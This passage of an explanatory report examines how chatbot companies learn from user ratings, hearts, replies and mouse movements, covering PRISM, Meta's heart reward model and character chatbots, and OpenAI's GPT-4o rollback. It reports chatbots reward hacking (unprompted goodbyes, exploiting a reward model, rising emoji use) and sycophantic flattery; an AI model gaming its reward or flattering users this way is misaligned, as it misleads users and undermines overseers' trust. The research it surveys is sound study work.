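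All four choices would look ordinary in a log. Researchers can come closer to meeting the conditions by paying people to read several answers side by side and rate each one. If those ratings still don't match what people say they want, a company has less reason to trust a single thumbs-up.

### Four answers to the same message

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings of answers and stated preferences from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In a survey, participants first used sliders to show how important qualities of an AI's answers were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They also wrote a few sentences of instructions for an ideal AI.

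They then held about six conversations each. Some could be on any subject, some were about their values and some were about a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 language models, which the researchers had told to keep their answers to 50 words, answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite answer had done on the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

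Kirk and colleagues call the ratings "contextual preferences" because revealed preference, a term from economics, depends on assumptions like the four above. They also found that people's reasons for their choices were only weakly related to the priorities they had stated beforehand.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this mismatch using 29,347 of the rated answers from 1,396 participants. They measured twelve features of each answer's text, including seven meant to capture qualities from the survey and five that the survey did not ask about. The table shows how much a typical difference (one standard deviation) in some of these features changed the rating when the same person compared answers to the same message.

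| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.9 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.6 |
| Words of caution | Yes, as safety | About 0 |

Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on the screen accounted for 19.5 per cent of the variation in these ratings. Adding the seven survey-based measures raised this to 22.6 per cent, and adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1 per cent. So length, formatting and refusals predicted ratings at least as well as the measures of what people had said they cared about.

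People who gave a quality higher priority didn't detectably reward it more in their ratings, at least by these text measures. The average effect was 0.09 points, with a plausible range of −0.08 to 0.25.

### Whether people know what they want

The text measures were too crude to show that people don't know what they want. Chen and colleagues measured factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words, so a false sentence full of names and dates would score well. This count was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought an answer was.

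Chen and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on people's impressions. They used the judgements of half the participants to work out how factual, safe or creative each model seemed. In the other half, people who gave factuality a higher priority tended to give higher ratings to models that the first half had found factual, and the same was true on average across the seven qualities. The average effect was 0.93 points, which is small but much larger than before. When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, the effect disappeared.

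They consider four explanations for this pattern, which may all be partly true:

- People may lack insight into their own judgements. In that case, the mismatch should persist even with good measures, and it shrank.
- The text measures may not capture what people mean by words such as "factual". The better match with people's impressions supports this.
- The better match may come partly from averaging. Combining many people's impressions removes noise, and models that seemed good on one quality usually seemed good on the others too. The impressions also covered only answers that people had already chosen as their favourites.
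- People may want different things in different situations. Length mattered more in conversations about controversial topics, for example, and refusals cost an answer less.

Limited self-knowledge probably still plays some part. The reasons people gave closely matched their impressions of an answer but had little relation to its measured features. Someone who picks the longer of two answers may say, perhaps correctly, that it was more informative, without realising how much its length contributed to that impression.

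But people did know something about their taste in length when they described it concretely. Those who asked for shorter answers in their free-form comments after a conversation gave length less weight when rating answers in later conversations. Their priorities among the seven abstract qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave length. The software that searched the comments missed most requests for shorter answers, so the finding covers only people who asked plainly.

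### How much personal information helps

Chen and colleagues also tested whether knowing about a person helps predict which of two answers they will rate higher. A model with no personal information got 65.8 per cent of pairs right. Adding someone's stated priorities, earlier comments or past ratings improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better model of what people like in general, still without personal information, improved it by 1.11 points.

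People's taste for length varied enough that, if it follows a bell curve, roughly one person in eleven would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. But six conversations are too few to identify who those people are. When Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's tastes from each half of their conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. A year of Marta's chats might reveal much more, although predictions in this study didn't clearly improve as people's histories grew.

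In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed personalised models to the people whose ratings had shaped them. Of the 530 participants from the original study who returned in September 2025, 92 per cent agreed that the instructions they had written for an ideal AI in 2023 still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, but fewer than half chose to edit the instructions, and most edits were small.

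Each participant then chatted with four models without knowing which was which. They picked the best of the four opening answers and later rated each whole conversation out of 100.

| Model | Picked as best opening answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, with an adjustment for this person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
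| Ordinary Llama model from Meta | 22.0% | |
| Llama model given a written description of this person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from other people's ratings, and the personal adjustment added only about 1.5 points. This fits Chen and colleagues' result, but both studies use the same original ratings, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

The models trained on ratings wrote longer answers, flattered people more and behaved more like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings for all three. Ratings also rose with how specific and tailored the content was, by 4.9 points for each point on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.3 points for flattery and excessive agreement.

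For a company that relies on implicit feedback, the most worrying result is how weakly people's behaviour during the chats matched their stated preferences. Which model each person wrote to first, and how much they wrote to each, agreed with their explicit judgements about the best model only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time. With four models, chance agreement would be 25 per cent. By contrast, people's ratings agreed with the price they said they would pay 72 per cent of the time. So Marta's ten minutes on sisters may be very weak evidence of whether she thought the chatbot was any good.

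Participants also found methods that learn from stated preferences and ratings more acceptable (74 on a 100-point scale) than methods that infer preferences from things like chat history, demographics or psychological traits (53).

### One word for different wishes

The written instructions help to explain why a slider marked "factual" predicts so little. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed all 1,500 of them in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* and found that 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, while no other value came up in more than a quarter. Some of those who wanted truth asked for sources, others for expert opinion, and some for unpopular views. Two people could therefore both set the slider to 90 and disagree about which answer deserved the higher rating.

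On other subjects they disagreed openly. Some wanted an AI that behaves like a person and others wanted the opposite. They were also divided over safety restrictions. Many made conditional requests, such as one behavior by default and another if the user asks for it. A choice between two answers can't record a condition like that, or how strongly someone feels.

The percentages are approximate because two people who coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what first came to mind, and someone who didn't mention safety may still care about it a lot.

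### What interviews bring out

Ratings can also hide criticism. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), American crowdworkers each chatted with one of six well-known models for 10 to 15 minutes, and an AI then interviewed them about it. Across the 1,206 retained sessions, participants rated their chatbot 4.58 out of 5 on average. But when a language model scored the general impressions from their interviews on a scale from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), the average was 1.97.

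The two measures were only weakly related, and some chatbots ranked quite differently on them. Llama had the highest average rating of the six but the second-lowest score for general impressions. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest average rating and the second-highest general-impressions score.

The interviews probably exaggerate people's dissatisfaction somewhat, since the interviewer was supposed to ask what could be better. The ratings are probably too generous, like those that crowdworkers gave Anthropic's interviewer, since these workers needed a 99 per cent approval rate on earlier tasks to take part. A company that saw only the ratings would think it had little to fix, but the interviews showed that people wanted current information, pictures and more personal answers.

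They also wanted shorter answers. "The bot talks too much," one participant said. This may not contradict the PRISM ratings, because the PRISM models had been told to stay within 50 words, so even a "long" answer there was only a paragraph. Liu and colleagues report nearly 2,300 words of replies in an average chat of about ten exchanges, or roughly 230 words per reply. People may well want answers of between 40 and 200 words.

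### Engagement and stated preference on social media

Social media companies have more experience learning from users' behaviour than chatbot companies. Their ranking systems predict which posts a user will like, share, reply to or linger over, and researchers have compared the resulting feeds with what users say they want.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 users in February 2023, and the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. They asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users valued the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations). Twitter's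 own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want can be partisan too, though the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

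*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) directly compared feeds with people's values, using Schwartz's list of 19 values, as did the study of the chatbot Day. Among 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), people's stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted.

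The posts people liked and shared fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to had almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to argue, and according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that when users argue with posts, the algorithm shows them more posts to argue with, but they haven't tested this experimentally, and only 149 participants provided usable data on their own reactions.

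This finding is awkward for chatbots because users mostly interact with them by replying. When Marta writes back five times about the greedy landlord, she may be enjoying the conversation or trying to correct the chatbot.

People can also feel a difference that their behaviour doesn't show. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election. After the election, a feed ranked by engagement contained nearly 80 per cent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one. People who used another feed, designed to limit the influence of extreme users, said it was more enjoyable than the engagement feed after the election. Yet the engagement feed hardly changed how much people posted, liked or shared.

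For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia studied 20 young Americans who had reacted to low-quality news although they said they wanted little or none of it. One reported liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more. The researchers left out people who showed no gap, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is.

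Asking people what they want can modestly improve their social media feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved of 67 per cent of posts in feeds based on an interview about what they wanted, compared with 60 per cent in the standard feed. The interview-based feeds also matched 61 per cent of participants' choices between pairs of posts, while the standard feed matched 48 per cent, no better than chance.

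### Which to believe when they disagree

The argument for trusting people's behaviour over what they say they want is that they describe an idealised version of themselves. It is easy to say that you want facts, and in PRISM nearly everyone did: helpfulness and factuality both averaged about 89 out of 100. Such answers don't help much in choosing between two drafts. Ratings also capture things nobody thought to ask about, such as annoyance at refusals. In PRISM-X, people preferred models trained on ratings to a model given a description of the person, even though the ratings were two years old.

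That last result is less decisive than it looks. Half of the participants used a model that had only basic facts about them, such as their age, gender and employment. The models with descriptions also wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of their poor results. The models were fairly small, and a more capable one would probably make better use of a description.

The case against relying on behaviour, such as ratings, is that it reflects impulses and surface features as well as real preferences, and that training can exaggerate the influence of the first two. When answers are limited to 50 words, longer ones often say more, but a model that learns from those ratings that longer is better may keep adding words well after they stop helping. Flattery may work the same way, since it is pleasant once but could be harmful as a habit.

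Companies can use more than one source of information about what users want. In the 2025 version of their study, Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use those predictions in ranking. Experts from seven large platforms agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. A chatbot company could similarly ask users for concrete wishes, such as shorter answers, and give those wishes more weight than session length.

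It would still need a way to tell whether it had chosen well. Chen and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches a person's rating, and PRISM-X judges models mainly by the ratings and rankings they receive within an hour. If Marta asks for short answers but rates long ones higher, both methods count the long ones as better. To find out whether she would stand by those ratings, someone would have to show her the same answers again a week later, after she had tried to use them to get her deposit back.

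## How users' reactions become training signals

Researchers can pay people to compare several answers carefully, but a chatbot company mostly has to rely on what its users do. Few users rate replies, and those who react usually just tap once. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how Meta turned one such reaction, a heart, into a training signal for its general-purpose chatbot, Meta AI.

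### From a tap to a training example

Suppose Marta chats with Meta AI on her phone after a bad shift. It cheers her up, and when she says goodnight, it replies that it hopes tomorrow goes better. She presses and holds the message and picks a heart, as she might with a message from her sister.

About 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages get a heart. Hearts are most common in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. Han and colleagues call the heart implicit feedback. Marta's heart is a borderline case because she expressed a feeling on purpose, but nobody had asked her for a judgement and she probably didn't think she was training anything.

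The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted which new users would still be active in their second week. When the share of the chatbot's first-day replies that a user marked with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher. For the same increase in thumbs-up, the odds were 5 per cent higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7 per cent lower. People who enjoy talking to an AI are likely both to tap hearts and to come back, so these figures don't show that hearts measure how much good the chatbot did.

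Han and colleagues then assembled a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, and a model could have been right 99.9 per cent of the time by never predicting one. The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts to 10 per cent. At the usual rate, collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages.

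The standard reward model learns from pairs of answers, but Marta saw only one reply, so there was nothing to compare it with. Han and colleagues instead trained a small Llama model to give each reply a probability p of getting a heart. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label. Marta's reply has y = 1, so only the first term counts. If the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61, and if it gave 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. For a reply without a heart, the two penalties swap.

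When Han and colleagues discarded one reply from each pair in a public set of comparisons, the model trained on the remaining single replies was about 3 per cent worse at choosing between replies than one trained on full pairs. The gap narrowed with more data. But every reply in that test had actually been judged, whereas most of the zeros in Meta's data come from people who didn't react.

### What a score of 0.5 means

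Because the researchers added so many hearts, the model's scores are much higher than the real chances. The training data had one heart for every nine replies without one. In real use there is one for every 999. Each reply without a heart in the training data therefore stands for 111 real ones (999 / 9), and to get from a score to a real chance, one has to divide the odds by 111:

real odds = score / (1 − score) × 1/111

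A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1 in the training data, which become 1 to 111 in real use, or a chance of about 0.9 per cent. A score of 0.9 becomes 7.5 per cent, and a score of 0.1, the average in the training data, becomes 0.1 per cent, the average in real use. (This assumes that the researchers picked at random among the replies with hearts and among those without.)

The correction doesn't change which of two replies scores higher, so a company that only wants to pick the better one can ignore it. But it matters to anyone who reads the score as a measure of approval, because a reply whose uncorrected score suggests that half the users would love it will get a heart less than 1% of the time.

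### Why no heart doesn't mean dislike

Marta may well have liked the 999 other replies too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with a simple product:

observed reaction = liking × reacting

Each term is 1 or 0, so a company sees a reaction only if the user liked the reply and did something about it. A zero could mean that the user disliked the reply, or liked it and moved on. People also react more to some kinds of reply than to others. For example, Wang and colleagues, several of whom work for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, say that users often copy a useful fact but rarely copy a good line in a conversation.

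Ranking messages by hearts can reverse users' actual preferences if they react to some kinds of message more readily than others. Suppose users like 80 per cent of the chatbot's answers about deposits but only 60 per cent of its goodnight messages. If they put a heart on 0.05 per cent of the deposit answers they like and 1 per cent of the goodnights they like, deposit answers get hearts 0.04 per cent of the time and goodnights 0.6 per cent. The goodnights get hearts 15 times as often, although users like a smaller share of them.

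Wang and colleagues propose training two models together, one to estimate whether users like a reply and the other to estimate how likely they are to react. They prove that this gives the right answer on average if both estimates are correct. That is a lot to assume, because a company can't tell from reactions alone how many users liked a reply. If 0.04 per cent of replies get a heart, users may have liked 80 per cent of all replies and reacted to 0.05 per cent of those they liked, or liked 40 per cent and reacted to 0.1 per cent of those. The researchers tested their method on public datasets of explicit ratings, hiding some ratings to imitate users who don't react. The method did well, but the researchers had chosen the rule for which ratings to hide.

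### What Meta got for more hearts

Before using the heart model for training, Han and colleagues checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They averaged its scores on each version's replies to 10,000 fixed prompts and compared these averages with how much the rate of hearts from real users had changed when Meta tested each version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, which is still strong. But nobody had trained these versions to win hearts, and a measure can become less reliable once a company starts training for it.

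The researchers then trained three versions of a larger Llama model. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, based on expert annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random.

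| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a margin of error from under 1 per cent to nearly 19 per cent. Han and colleagues also treated every message as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real margins are probably wider.

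The losses in the table are fairly clearly due to how people react to refusals. They rarely put a heart on one, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the heart model gave valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but it barely helped. They left the cases in and relied on the safety model to compensate, which it did only partly.

The researchers also found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded it was likely to be useful only for tone and style. The chatbots trained on it became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Longer answers did better in the PRISM ratings, but the length of these chatbots' answers hardly changed because the researchers had made sure the heart model's scores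 depended little on length.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, since people tend to tap one as they leave. The aggressive version learned to sign off with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", sometimes when the user wasn't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Even the moderate version once replied to a greeting partway through a conversation by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

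Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Meta had picked hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back, but the chatbot learned to end the conversation. The live test counted hearts, so we don't know whether more people returned.

### Meta's entertainment characters

Meta also runs AI characters that people create and talk to for fun on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta's stated aim was to increase engagement, and the team used people's chats much more heavily than their reactions.

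Filters first removed unsafe chats and ones that could identify someone. Software then dropped near-duplicates, and the team adjusted the mix of what was left. At least 10 per cent of the sample had to be the first turn of a conversation, and no character could supply more than 3 per cent. The 3 per cent cap stops one popular character from dominating the sample, but it doesn't limit how much one user can contribute.

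Paid annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. They also flagged needless refusals and formulaic answers, and rewrote bad replies. A preference model learned to predict their rankings, using the standard formula for pairwise comparisons. Smaller models learned to predict whether users wrote back within ten minutes, tapped a heart, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or left written feedback. These models used the same binary cross-entropy loss that Han and colleagues used for hearts.

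The annotators' judgements supplied the main reward. Nie and colleagues considered users' reactions too noisy even after a lot of filtering. They dropped the model for heart reactions and used only the models that predicted whether a user would write back or give a thumbs-up, to help rank candidate replies when building training data.

But even the annotators' judgements were not very stable. A preference model trained on rankings up to September 2024 predicted the choices annotators made in live chats over the next three months only 50 to 51 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Adding the newer rankings raised accuracy on live chats to 65 per cent overall. The annotators may not have changed their minds, since the chatbot and the conversations had changed. Still, if "engaging" were one fixed quality, a model that had learned it by September would probably do better than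 chance in the following months.

Each new version then went through a week-long test on randomly chosen users. *Breadth* was the average share of the test's periods in which a user engaged at all. *Depth* was the average amount of engagement among users who engaged, though Nie and colleagues don't say whether they measured it in messages, minutes or something else. If people had been using the characters on two days out of seven, a breadth gain of 8.8 per cent would raise that to about 2.2 days.

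Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024 did better than the version before. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. Some of the improvement came from adding pictures rather than from learning what people like to read. Letting characters make pictures on request added 1.7 per cent to breadth, and letting them send pictures unprompted was the main reason for a further 2.1 per cent.

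A model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version had 10.6 per cent more depth than one trained on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. A company that wants such gains has a reason to keep collecting conversations indefinitely.

### Version 12 and the trouble with reactions

Version 12 was the exception. Its breadth was flat (+0.05 per cent) and its depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The reward model's scores on users' chats had given little sign of a problem. In 70.7 per cent of comparisons on those chats, the model rated version 12's reply above the previous version's, while successful versions usually won 50 to 65 per cent. But on chats from Meta's internal testing, version 12 won only 43.7 per cent.

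Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes on the kind of chats it was trained on. Emoji use had also risen sharply around that time. The team now treats a very high win rate as a warning, aims for about 60 per cent and tries to stay below 65.

The models of users' reactions would not have caught the problem. The scores from the models for writing back and thumbs-up trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. Nie and colleagues found four biases that made such models unsuitable as a direct reward:

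- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the answer that follows. The model learns to prefer long answers over questions, even when the question made the answer possible.
- **Ending bias.** People tend to react at the end of a chat, when thanks and flattery are common, so the model learns to reward flattery.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and requests for pictures. A model can predict reactions well by recognising the kind of chat, without judging the reply.
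- **Confounding context.** If the user was already happy, the model gives a high score to whatever comes next.

The last two also cast doubt on one of the heart model's results. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85 per cent of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from detecting cheerful goodbyes like Marta's, which doesn't help a company choose between two replies to the same message.

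Correcting the reward model isn't always enough either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on.

### The GPT-4o update

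On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes, including ones to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably made the shift toward flattery worse. OpenAI published no test of the ratings on their own, so we can't say how much of the flattery they caused.

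The checks before release mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' reactions. It later called this "the wrong call". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

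The release test failed for largely the same reason as the training. If a company trains a chatbot on approval and then checks it by asking whether users approve, the check can't reveal a mistake in the training. An experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) shows how relying on approval can penalise accuracy. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned about 400 people to versions of one model with different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version. But participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. They rated the versions told to flatter people no higher than the ordinary one, so users seem to have penalised disagreement more than they rewarded extra praise. By contrast, participants in *Sycophantic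 AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) did trust a flattering model more.

### Learning from what users write next

People give much more feedback in words than in taps. When Marta writes "no, I meant the deposit, not the rent", she tells the chatbot that it went wrong and how. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such remarks in WildChat and LMSYS, a second public collection from a site where people compare models. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

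Praise was rare, and it didn't always mean the model had responded well. The messages that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and when Liu and colleagues read some of them, they found users thanking the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its rules and used praise to encourage it. A company that rewarded every response users praised would reward some of these answers too.

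Complaints looked more promising, so the researchers tested whether a model could learn from them. They had a stronger model rewrite each failed answer, either using the user's complaint or from scratch, and trained smaller models on the results. In one comparison, using the complaints raised a model's score on short questions from 5.8 to 6.3 out of 10 but lowered its score on a harder set from 52 to 32. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess users' unspoken wishes may make it worse at following clear instructions.

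Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and the tests are flawed. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them, with or without the kind of correction a user might send. The larger of their two models fixed 96 per cent of the errors with the correction and 86 per cent without it. With complaints from real chats, the figures were 89 and 70 per cent, and the smaller model gained even more. But in real chats where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that answer just 34 to 54 per cent of the time, often choosing a more polished one that was still wrong.

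This objection is serious because Liu and colleagues also relied on AI judges. But the evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real chats. The planted corrections were accurate by design, whereas users' complaints are often inaccurate. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the software about whether a real complaint had been resolved (kappa 0.24).

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard much of the feedback. Their software classified only 47.9 per cent of the real feedback as applicable to everyone who asks the same question. In their example of feedback that isn't, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. That request is little help in improving a general chatbot, but it probably reveals more about the user's values than correcting a fact would. Filtering out such feedback to get a cleaner signal about answers can therefore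 remove information about users.

### Mouse movements and eye movements

A user can leave a signal without reacting at all. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) got permission from 59 online workers to record their mouse movements and, through their webcams, where they were looking, about ten times a second. The workers asked chatbots 1,336 questions about topics they had chosen. For roughly half of the questions, they saw two answers and said which they preferred.

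Models correctly predicted people's choices about 55 per cent of the time from the text of the answers alone, and 64 per cent of the time when mouse and gaze data were added. People tended to spend longer on the answer they liked and to read further into it. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, mainly because people have to scroll through a long answer, and accuracy was still 63 per cent without gaze data.

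These figures are probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues used all their data, including the choices they later tested on, to select the 50 most informative measurements. When they kept every measurement, accuracy was 61 per cent.

The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10, and the average improvement was 0.12 points with predictions from text and 0.35 with predictions that included mouse movements. Training on the preferences people had stated improved scores by only 0.11 points. This may be partly because the training method could give more weight to confident predictions, while the stated preferences came with no measure of confidence. Humans checked the AI judge on only 30 prompts for one model.

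This is the most covert kind of elicitation in this section. Marta knows that she tapped a heart, and she could guess that someone might read her complaint. But she is unlikely to think of scrolling as giving an opinion, and she can't use a website without doing it. Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Browsers require permission before a website can use a webcam, but a website can record mouse movements without asking.

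### Which values the chatbot learns

Companies often say that such methods align a chatbot with users' values. Han and colleagues write mostly about preferences, and they say that a heart is only a stand-in for satisfaction. Their model learned to predict only how likely a user in a similar conversation would be to put a heart on a given reply.

In practice, it learned to rate cheerful replies above neutral ones, farewells above follow-up questions, and compliance above refusal. It learned very little about whether a reply was true. The preference model for Meta's characters learned which of two replies a paid annotator would find more engaging. None of these qualities is a value such as fairness or loyalty. Marta's heart doesn't show whether she cares more about fairness than comfort, and the model keeps no profile of her that could record this.

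People's opinions could still influence training indirectly. Suppose tenants and landlords each give hearts when the chatbot takes their side. The heart model reads up to ten turns of conversation, so it could learn to reward agreement with whoever is talking. If most hearts come from tenants, it could also learn to slightly prefer the tenant's side when a conversation gives no clue about the user. Neither Meta paper set out to measure these effects, but the flattering version of GPT-4o suggests that the first possibility is real.

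Users supplied evidence about which replies please them, but Meta set the system's broader aims, including how much pleasing users should matter. It decided that helpfulness should count for 0.7 and hearts for 0.1, and that the entertainment characters should aim for engagement.

### Users or paid raters

Han and colleagues have a principled reason for using hearts. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines and judge answers to questions they never asked, whereas real users have their own goals and circumstances. On this view, a chatbot should satisfy the people who use it, and a company that relies on annotators replaces users' priorities with its own.

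There are good reasons to train chatbots on users' reactions. An annotator can see that an answer about deposits is clear and polite, but Marta, who asked the question, knows whether it dealt with her problem. A company's guidelines can also impose its caution or taste on hundreds of millions of people who don't share it. Users' reactions cover far more subjects and situations than any company could pay people to judge.

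But the argument supports listening to users in general, and hearts are a very small part of what users could tell a company. They come from people who like tapping hearts, at the moments when people tend to tap them. Users also often ask about things they don't know, so they can't tell whether the answer is true, whereas an annotator with time and a reference book can check. The helpfulness and safety scores that fell as hearts rose were predictions of annotators' judgements, so someone who trusts users more than annotators could blame part of the drop on annotators' prejudice, but prejudice is a less plausible explanation for why a chatbot would say goodbye to someone who has just said hello.

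Nie and colleagues, at the same company, took the opposite approach in training, but they used the week-long tests with users to decide which version was better. That split seems sensible, since version 12 scored well on a reward model but did not satisfy the people who talked to it. Its weakness is that the tests favour the version people use more, which may not be the one they would choose if asked.

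The GPT-4o episode doesn't settle the argument. The expert testers noticed something that early users' approval had hidden. But OpenAI was monitoring user feedback after the release when it concluded that the update had gone wrong, and it thanked the people who had spoken up. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped make the chatbot flatter people, but within days users were complaining about the flattery in writing.

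## When the chatbot changes the opinions it records

What the chatbot writes may also change Marta's opinions. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' approval, and the chatbot tends to take the tenant's side. After a few months of chatting, Marta agrees with it a little more than she used to, and she taps a heart when it criticises a landlord. The company treats the new log as evidence of what she wants and trains the next version on it, even though some of the opinions it records came from its own chatbot.

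Survey organisations try to avoid changing the opinions they record. They train interviewers to read each question as written, to show no reaction to the answers and to keep their own opinions to themselves. Even careful questioning can have some effect. In the experiment on AI interviews about immigration, people's answers shifted although the AI only asked for their reasons. Companies can't train a companion chatbot like a survey interviewer, because users want it to react when they talk about things like Marta's landlord.

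### From 40 to 53

An invented example shows how the loop could work. On a scale from 0 (always sides with landlords) to 100 (always sides with tenants), Marta starts at 40. The chatbot's replies amount to the views of someone at 60, and each session closes 2 per cent of the gap between them. The first session moves her by 0.4 points, the next by slightly less, and so on. After n sessions:

Marta's position = 60 − 20 × 0.98^n

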